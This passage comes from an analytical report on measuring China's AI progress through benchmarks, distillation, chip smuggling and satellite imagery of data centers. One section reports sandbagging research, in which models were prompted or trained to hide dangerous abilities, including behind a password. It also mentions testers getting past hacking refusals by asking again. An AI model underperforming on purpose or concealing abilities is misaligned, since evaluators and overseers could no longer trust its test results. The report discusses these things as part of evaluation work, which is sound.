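In mathematics, scores are nearly at the maximum. On one of CAISI's tests, a set of 30 competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 97.1 and GPT-5.5 scored 100. The gap between the highest and lowest of these scores is smaller than the 3.3 points that one problem is worth. On another of the mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored higher than Mythos Preview. A small change in procedure can outweigh differences of this size. CAISI used an answer format recommended by Z.ai, and without it GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5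 to 10 percent lower. Scores on science questions are also close together and near the maximum. In Moonshot AI's own table, all six models scored between 91 and 94.1 on GPQA Diamond, a test written by PhD-level experts.

Computing budgets matter more on long tasks, where a model can keep trying. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI allows up to a million weighted tokens per task, and UK AISI allows 100 million tokens for a simulated attack on a company network. But token prices differ between models. At advertised prices, such an attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about seventy attempts with the Chinese model for the price of one with Opus. UK AISI says its setup probably understates the abilities of open-weight models slightly, because its staff did not tune it for them.

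By contrast, scaling01 argues that benchmarks understate the American lead. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 says it uses more tokens per answer than American models. In a race, that would limit how many copies China could run on a given number of chips. V4 Pro's low price is only weak evidence against this, since a company can sell below cost.

### Distillation

A follower can also catch up through distillation. In the simplest form, it sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's attempts. Neither method requires the stronger model's weights.

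On November 20, 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published the results of a seven-month inquiry (announced in House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026). The report, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee, finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect those models' outputs. The select committee had made a narrower accusation in 2025, when it concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1 (quoted in Mahmood, 2026).

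The Chinese government had already answered similar charges in September, when several US agencies issued a joint advisory. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that the Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The ministry also defended distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too. The dispute is therefore partly about whether distillation is legitimate, and less about whether it happens.

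Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation has narrowed the gap. The committees relied partly on classified briefings, which outsiders can't check. Progress at Chinese laboratories sped up from around August to October 2025. The blogger scaling01 considered this a possible sign of large-scale distillation, but thought it was weak evidence. Catching up may be easier even without distillation, because the leaders have already shown which methods work.

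Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, could make a model look closer to the frontier than it is by raising scores most on tasks that resemble those answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse on hacking. This is plausible because public American models often block hacking requests, which leaves fewer answers to copy. Nobody has tested the explanation.

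If the gains are real, the measured gap is correct, but it is weaker evidence of what the follower could do alone. A shrinking gap might show only that a breakthrough is easy to replicate for a company that can query the original model every day.

The committees also doubt that China is still safely six months behind in areas such as hacking. They cite an unnamed American developer, which reported in September 2026 that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had launched Mythos Preview five months earlier. A month after that report, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months across a whole set of hacking tests. The two figures differ by only a month or two, which is well within the disagreement between methods, so neither figure disproves the other.

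### Could a model score low on purpose?

Most of these problems make the follower look stronger than it is. A government that wanted to conceal its progress would want its models to look weaker, which is technically possible. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous abilities while keeping their other scores up. They also trained models to hide particular abilities until the user entered a password.

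There is no public evidence that a Chinese developer has done this. Anzen Research ran a small independent audit of K3 and found that the model almost always recognized that it was being tested. A model would need that ability to lower its scores only during tests, but having the ability doesn't show that it does so. UK AISI saw V4 Pro refuse some hacking tasks, but its testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times, which suggests ordinary safety training more than a hidden lock.

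Commercial developers have little reason to deliberately lower their models' benchmark scores, because high scores attract customers and investors. Publishing the weights makes this riskier, since anyone can retrain the model and see whether its scores rise. A government that wanted to hide a strong model could more easily keep it unreleased.

Some foreign tests already understate what American models can do, without anyone intending to deceive. Moonshot's table, for example, compares K3 with the public version of Fable 5, including its fallback to a weaker model. CAISI, by contrast, tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their system-level safeguards off to measure their full ability. Chinese analysts who rely on the public versions would therefore tend to underestimate the American lead in hacking.

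### Kimi K3 from release to evaluation

K3 offers an unusually complete record of how quickly independent results follow a release.

| Date in 2026 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | 0 | Moonshot releases K3 and its own benchmark results |
| July 17 | 1 | First outside rankings, including third place on the Artificial Analysis index |
| July 23 | 7 | British and American government testers publish a preliminary assessment of its hacking ability |
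| July 27 | 11 | Moonshot publishes the weights |
| August 12 | 27 | The government testers update their assessment |

A week after the release, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed K3 far behind the leading American models in cyberattack ability, although the early rankings had supported the view that China had nearly caught up. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, K3 scored 32 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026) reported the next day in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The most serious outcome is being able to run any code on the target, which K3 achieved in none of the 41 tasks and the strongest models achieved in 20 on average.

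In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company.

The testers worked quickly, before Moonshot had published K3's weights, and the way the model was hosted let them run only some of their hacking tests. They based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone and did not convert it into a lag in months. After Moonshot published the weights, the security company Irregular could run K3 on its own machines. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 strong on short, well-defined tasks, including some that involved breaking into several computers.

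Evaluations of other models took longer to appear. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI's full report is dated July 8, 22 days later. But the report cites Z.ai's market value as of July 17, so the published version came out at least a month after the release.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, before publishing the weights, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) covered it the same day. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months came 63 days after the announcement, and the Japanese institute's evaluation came 77 days after it. On October 29, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

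## How soon do chip imports, smuggling and chip production come to light?

The public has often learned of restricted chips reaching China, or of advances in Chinese chipmaking, a year or more later, although chips should give earlier warning than benchmark scores. Anthropic held back Mythos for only about four months, so a company could train a model on smuggled chips and release it before anyone reported the smuggling.

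| Event | When it happened | Public by | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7-nanometer chips from SMIC | July 2021 or earlier | July 2022 | 12 or more |
| Taiwanese-made silicon for Huawei's AI chips | from 2023 | October 2024 | about 10 to 22 |
| Shipments of Nvidia chips through Vietnam | July and October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 to 11 |
| Megaspeed's first large imports | 2023, or 2022 by another account | October 2025 | 21 or more |
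| Start of the Supermicro scheme | October 2023 to 2024 | March 2026 | 14 to 29 |
| Largest known batch in that scheme | April and May 2025 | March 2026 | 10 to 11 |

### Legal imports

Legal trade is recorded most regularly. China's customs administration publishes detailed import figures about three weeks after each month ends, and the US Census Bureau takes about five weeks. But the categories are too broad to be very useful. AI chips share a customs code with the processors in phones and cars, and servers full of AI chips are counted as computers. The figures include the value and quantity for each category and country, but not the model. China also records imports by country of origin, so a chip that Nvidia designs in California and has made in Taiwan appears as Taiwanese.

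Company filings reveal more about the seller than about the buyer. Nvidia reports its sales every quarter, usually within about four weeks of the quarter's end, so a sale on the first day of a quarter becomes public about four months later, and only as part of a total. Its breakdown by country can mislead. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, customers with billing addresses in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but products shipped there accounted for less than 2 percent. Sudden events become public faster because American companies have to report important ones within four business days. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed the export license requirement for its H20 chip six calendar days after learning of it.

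An export license would be a better sign, since the application lists the chip, the buyer and the quantity before anything ships. But the US government keeps individual licenses confidential, so no one else gets this warning.

Even when the US allows chip sales to China, the chips may not arrive. On December 8, 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has better memory. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nvidia had made about 250,000 H200s for China by early March 2026. Nvidia then reportedly stopped production because Beijing had not yet approved the imports. A count of chips leaving the factory would have overstated China's computing capacity.

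Beijing has an easier task in tracking American computing capacity. Nvidia publishes its sales, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, talks openly about future ones. In March 2026 he predicted that Nvidia would sell at least $1 trillion worth of its two newest chip families through 2027. Many of these chips will go to American data centers, so Chinese analysts can learn of new capacity before it is built.

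### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

The largest smuggling case so far involves servers from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American manufacturer. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that three people linked to Supermicro used a company in Southeast Asia as a front for Chinese buyers. The front company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

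Prosecutors unsealed the indictment on March 19, 2026, ten months after that batch. The scheme began around 2024 according to Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), or around October 2023 according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October 2026. The charges against the other two remain allegations.

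The defendants allegedly tried to prolong the delay by deceiving auditors and inspectors. As the orders grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and started audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants then arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the front company had enough data-center space for its servers. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replica servers for inspections such as an audit in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, a surveillance camera recorded the contractor and a broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the same replicas. An inspector who checks only the location and number of servers can therefore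 miss a diversion.

Less detailed evidence of the smuggling appeared much sooner. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips had reached China since April, and it repeatedly mentioned Supermicro's servers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, notes that some of these servers may have been the ones in the indictment. Reporters can talk to the sellers because selling such chips is legal inside China and sellers need to find customers. The sales became public within about three months, but the route through Southeast Asia took ten months to come to light.

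Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is a harder case because nobody has shown publicly that its chips went to China. It split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, and its Malaysian subsidiary quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia products. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* brought this to public attention in October 2025. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had found about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. The other 50,000 or so are unexplained, although some could have been in storage or in transit.

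The US Commerce Department had already opened its inquiry in 2024, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Investigators asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and in June they inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The two departments did not give this account until November 17, 2026, and they did not announce any charges.

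Megaspeed denies breaking any rules and says several inspections found no violations, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia says the diversion claims were "debunked" in 2025. If the imports began in 2023, US officials became suspicious at most about two years later. But two years after opening the inquiry, they still had not said publicly whether the chips reached China.

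### Estimating the smuggling that nobody has caught

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity. To get this figure, Epoch AI estimated the flow both from the places where chips leave legal trade (diversion) and from the Chinese market where they are sold (resale).

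The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 that total about 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Supermicro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up almost 90% of that total. Neither was public before October 2025, so a count of the publicly known cases in September 2025 would have reached 30,000 H100e at most.

Epoch AI then lowers its estimate because some allegations may be false and some diverted chips may not have reached China. It counts the Supermicro case at $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion and Megaspeed at zero to 50,000 chips, and takes roughly another fifth off the whole list. Because most smuggling probably goes unnoticed, it also raises the estimate by dividing by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light. Its central guess for this rate is 25 percent, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud have found rates of 25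 and 33 percent. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60.

The diversion estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with the uncertain numbers drawn at random from their ranges. The median is 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and that, for most of the period, each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumes that about 82 percent of the chips go through sellers, and adds the rest to account for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

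Finally, the model averages random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. Averaging narrows the interval, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. They are not fully independent, because several of the same cases appear in both estimates.

Much of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, as a simple division illustrates. The division is not Epoch AI's calculation, and it assumes that all the alleged chips reached China.

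| Assumed detection rate | Implied total in H100e |
|---|---|
| 80% | 282,000 ÷ 0.80 = about 353,000 |
| 25% | 282,000 ÷ 0.25 = about 1.1 million |
| 10% | 282,000 ÷ 0.10 = about 2.8 million |

The total changes eightfold even though the known cases stay the same. At 25 percent, the total is about twice Epoch AI's median for diversion, because the model discounts the allegations before dividing.

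The detection rate also depends on when cases are counted. Large cases take a year or two to surface, so a list compiled in April 2026 probably includes a smaller share of the smuggling from late 2025 than from early 2024. A recent fall in known cases would therefore be poor evidence that smuggling had fallen.

Two earlier estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) covered 2024, and a ChinaTalk analyst extended it to 2025. Epoch AI compares them in H100e, with 90 percent intervals:

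| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000), CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000), ChinaTalk | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), combined | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's figures are higher partly because it assumes that more of the smuggled chips were new, powerful models. The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI based its resale estimate on CNAS's method. CNAS relied on news reports and 132 online listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

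### Chips in trade and procurement records

Researchers also find chips in public records of single shipments, which, unlike national customs totals, often describe the goods. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) used such records to trace six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies. The shipments were worth $642,060 in total, and some had gone through Vietnam seven to eleven months before publication.

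In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, published the results of a larger search. It found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that had gone through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The latest shipment was at least eight months old when the results were published. C4ADS also concluded that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

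The report also covers purchases inside China, where universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS first published this finding in July 2026, in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, six to twelve months after the purchases. The chips are hard to spot because buyers often include them in large orders with many other products. For an earlier New York Times investigation, C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents.

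These records show that the trade exists and which routes it takes, but little about its size. The 50 shipments are worth about half a percent of what Supermicro's alleged front company spent, and C4ADS acknowledges that its findings almost certainly understate the flow. A purchase contract also doesn't show when a chip entered China. One institute bought four A100s, which American companies could sell there freely until October 2022.

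### Chips made in China

Chips made in China don't have to cross a border, so outsiders learn about them largely from teardowns. A laboratory buys a product, opens the chip's casing and examines the circuits under a microscope. The circuits' size and layout can reveal how the chip was made and often which factory made it.

In 2022 the Canadian company TechInsights took apart a bitcoin-mining machine. According to its report, *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, the main chip came from SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others). SMIC appeared to have used a 7-nanometer process, more advanced than any TechInsights had seen from it before, even though sanctions kept it from buying the best equipment. Stratfor's *China* (2022) relays a Bloomberg report that SMIC had been making the chip since at least July 2021, a year before the news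 came out. A teardown also requires a product that outsiders can buy, so TechInsights could not have examined the chip if SMIC had supplied it only to a military laboratory.

In October 2024, by contrast, TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also manufactures Nvidia's chips, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies' Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024). TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024) reports that TSMC then stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had ordered an identical chip.

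McGuire estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that TSMC made nearly three million dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. A teardown can't show this total because it examines only one or a few devices. Observers who assumed that SMIC made all these processors overestimated the output of China's factories and underestimated Huawei's stockpile.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. In June 2025 a US official told Congress that the company could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* gives a higher number, which came from people familiar with Huawei's plans who spoke to Bloomberg. The highest figure that year came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *Huawei Ascend Production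 Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark".

| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| US official, June 2025 | 200,000 at most | none given |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | about 300,000 without more foreign memory |
| Bloomberg's sources, 2025 | about 300,000 (910C only) | about 600,000 (910C only) |
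| McGuire, December 2025 | 400,000, or 800,000 in a high case | 1 million, or 2 million in a high case |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The figures differ partly because they count different things. The newer Ascend 910C contains two dies and the 910B only one, so a count of dies can be up to twice a count of chips. The official figure was for production capacity, and it may have left out chips that Huawei could assemble from TSMC's dies. These differences don't explain why Patel and colleagues' figure for the 910C alone (653,000) is about twice the figure from Bloomberg's sources (300,000).

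The 2026 forecasts of Huawei's chip output show how a sensible signpost can fail. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits next to the processor and feeds it data, as the main limit on Huawei's production. The US announced restrictions on HBM on December 2, 2024, and Samsung shipped seven million units to China before they took full effect at the end of the month. Patel's team expected the foreign supply to run out by the end of 2025 and Huawei's output to fall. Epoch AI now expects output almost to double. It estimates that the old stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 will support another 430,000 chips, and that a further 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese companies can make. Patel's team had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading models, and the chips that use it are less useful for some tasks.

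Wafers, the silicon discs from which factories cut dies, would give earlier warning, but the public can't count how many enter SMIC's production lines. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JPMorgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend processors, compared with three months for similar chips at TSMC. Anyone who could count the wafers going in would know Huawei's output more than half a year ahead.

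### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can use an AI chip without importing it, by renting time in a foreign data center and sending its data over the internet. Customs then has no import to record, and Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its smuggling estimate. US rules generally allow this, subject to restrictions on end use and checks against sanctions lists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (February 2026) called it a "path of least resistance" around controls on physical exports.

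The Wall Street Journal uncovered one such arrangement, in which the Shanghai company INF Tech got access to 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. The chips amount to more than 5,000 H100e, over twice the computing capacity that DeepSeek used for the final training run of V3.

Nobody has published a reliable total for Chinese companies' use of AI chips abroad. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence of a large overseas cluster of AI chips that a Chinese company both owned and operated, so most overseas use probably involves other companies' data centers. The operators of those data centers know who pays them but rarely publish it, and the customer on the contract may be a shell company. A bill before Congress would extend export controls to remote access. If it required licenses, the US government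 would get a record of the larger rentals, but the public would not.

In the Megaspeed case, too, if Chinese companies rent the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found, China may be getting more computing from those than from the 50,000 unexplained ones. Whether chips are rented or smuggled still matters for strategy, because Washington could order a data center to cut off a Chinese customer but can't retrieve a smuggled chip.

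### What a chip count reveals about capability

Chip counts are most useful for ruling things out. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100e in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. Adding the highest smuggling estimate, 1.6 million H100e, would still leave China far behind. The gap is so large that late and incomplete data are good enough for this comparison.

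National totals are much less useful for judging whether one Chinese company can train a frontier model, because training takes tens of thousands of chips working together and the totals don't show where the chips are. Epoch AI compares its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e with the American company xAI's total at the end of 2025. But xAI had a large share of its chips in one data center in Memphis, while a seller in China described typical orders of 200 or 300. The same total could mean a few enormous clusters or thousands of small ones. The 90 percent interval for smuggling is also 1.3 million H100e wide, almost five times the capacity of the Memphis data center, which McGuire described in December 2025 as the largest in operation.

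The H100e is a rough unit, which adds to the uncertainty. McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the Ascend 910C to be only 60 percent as good as an H100 in practice. When a model generates its answer, memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2028 would be roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed but 3.2 percent by memory speed. Estimates of how many copies of a model China can run should therefore use a different count from estimates of its training capacity.

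Finally, a chip count doesn't measure how well a developer uses its chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H100e, so a government whose trigger was a cluster of 50,000 would have had no warning of the model.

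## What do satellite images show of a data center, and how early?

Satellite images can give more than a year's warning of a large data center. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, the first building began operating 20 months after ground clearing started. At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, this took 16 months. Images also show where a large cluster could be, which national chip counts do not. But images show only the outside of a building, and an analyst first has to know which piece of land to look at.

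### How analysts find and read a site

Epoch AI keeps a free public database of large AI data centers. It says its analysts usually start with leads from news stories, company announcements, social media and older databases, then search the area on satellite images. For example, they read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, and found a large patch of freshly cleared land there on Google Earth. They recognized the buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana.

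From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so analysts check the equipment around it. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually sits outside or on the roof, in rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, mostly diesel, form another row along the walls. Power from the grid arrives at a substation. In the United States this is usually an open gray yard full of cables, while in China it is often inside a building.

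Local permits provide some details that satellite images don't. Because diesel generators pollute the air, American developers normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints of the whole site. But permits describe plans, which can change.

The analysts then estimate how much computing the site can hold. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the number and size of the fans into cooling capacity. From there the calculation has two steps:

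IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power needed per chip

IT power is the power available to the computers. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lights. The power per chip includes a share of the server and network around it. In Abilene, each building has about 103 megawatts of IT power. The Nvidia chips there need about two kilowatts each, so a building holds roughly 50,000 of them, the equivalent of 127,000 H100s.

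In principle, the real cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. In practice, Epoch AI's estimates have been closer. They were almost exact in the two cases where it knew the true capacity, and between 77 and 118 percent of a reference value in the others. But Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, so these checks are not fully independent. It expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can also make an estimate badly wrong. When the analysts mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts for the building.

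The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two sites, the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. At Colossus, estimates of total power based on the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. The author also inferred from the size of a new substation that it would supply about 150 megawatts, which matched the local utility's announcement. These results are encouraging, but the study is not an independent test of the method, because both sites were already well documented and the author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

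### From cleared ground to a trained model

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* has the most complete public timeline of a Chinese site.

| Date | What happened at the site | Estimated capacity in operation (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| October 8, 2023 | Builders start clearing land after an official ceremony | 0 |
| February 24, 2025 | Building 1 is structurally complete | 0 |
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 is operating | 19,000 |
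| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 is operating | 41,000 |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 is operating | 81,000 |

The analysts inferred from small details whether each building was operating. A satellite camera records different colors a moment apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored smears in the image. These smears appeared on Building 1's cooling towers in June 2025. In March 2026, water vapor was visible above some of the same towers but not above Building 4, where a crane was still standing. By May, Building 4's fans also showed smears, and cars were parked in front of the building.

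The cleared land at Horinger was an ambiguous early sign. Builders cleared three zones at the same time, but only two later got enough cooling for AI. An observer in October 2023 could see that something large was coming, but not how much of it would be for AI. The cooling equipment shows this, but it is installed late. In Abilene, Building 1 had its chillers in place by June 28, 2025, only three months before it was fully operational. A planner who acts on cleared land therefore has more than a year of warning but may be wrong about the site's purpose, and waiting for the chillers may leave only a few months.

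The images can also exist long before anyone publishes an analysis of them. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* dates its report on Horinger to November 6, 2026, almost 17 months after the first building started operating, although the database had listed the site somewhat earlier. American intelligence analysts may have been much faster.

In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which presented the hub's first 13 sites, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The lower figure was xAI's projection for Colossus 2. A site can also stall after the land is cleared. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, and in a February 2026 image of a planned Stargate site in Lordstown, Ohio, Epoch AI saw some cleared land but no large data center under construction. Outright cancellation seems rare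 at this stage. SynMax, which sells construction data, wrote that it had never seen a project cancelled after land clearing.

The end date of construction is less certain than the start date. Without better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* shows that buildings can look complete before they operate. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, but a month later Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI then estimated that the next two would start operating on May 23. It extrapolated its date for the last two buildings, November 1, from Building 3. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had in September, so Epoch AI added the seven months that it then thought Building 3 had needed. If Building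 3 started on May 23 instead, the same reasoning gives late November.

Company announcements can be further off than any of these estimates. In October 2024 the developer of the Ajman site, Khazna, said it would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. A press release on April 21, 2025 said the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the company had by then moved the end of the first phase to December 2026. A rival government that relied on the press releases would have expected the site to open more than a year too soon.

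Outsiders rarely know which building a company used to train a model, so the time from a data center's launch to a model's release is hard to measure. In one well-known case, xAI trained Grok 3 at Colossus. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier 2026) dates the site's launch to August 2024, and xAI released Grok 3 about six months later, in February 2025. If a new site took as long to build as Abilene's first building and then six months to produce a model, earthwork would begin 22 months before the release.

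xAI built Colossus in a disused appliance factory, so it had no land to clear. It said the work took 122 days, so the warning was at most about ten months. A company that trains its next model in a data center it already has gives no warning of this kind.

### How the signs fade with size

The researcher Joshua Clymer built an image classifier that sorts satellite pictures of buildings into data centers and everything else. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the classifier recognized every data center in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The paper does not report how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data center. In a search of a whole country, even a small rate of such errors would produce thousands of false alarms.

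With H100 chips, 10 megawatts corresponds to about 10,000 H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten explain why detection gets so much harder below this level.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chiller plants | much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
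| 100 | 0.1 MW | ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A data center of 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so an array of towers beside a small building is suspicious. The chillers of a 1,000 H100e data center look like those of a hospital. A data center of 100 H100e fits into a 12-meter container with no distinguishing features on the outside.

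The number of candidate sites also grows as the size threshold falls. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centers worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

DeepSeek's final training run for V3 used about 2,000 H100e, well below the size the classifier could recognize, and the chips for its earlier experiments could have been in other buildings. China relies on less efficient chips, which makes its sites somewhat easier to find. At Horinger's ratio of computing to power, 10,000 H100e would need about 21 megawatts instead of 10.

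Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10-megawatt threshold comes from one piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The threshold also applies only to buildings that nobody is deliberately hiding.

### Why few of the listed sites are Chinese

Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had located 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, counted in H100 equivalents. But the 15 percent figure dates from November 2025, when the database covered 2.5 million of roughly 15 million. By the end of March 2026 it covered 5.2 million of the 20.2 million, or 26 percent, according to Cottier. In December 2026, with 99 sites in the database, Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79. Coverage roughly tripled in about a year because Epoch AI looked for more sites, not because companies became that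 much more open.
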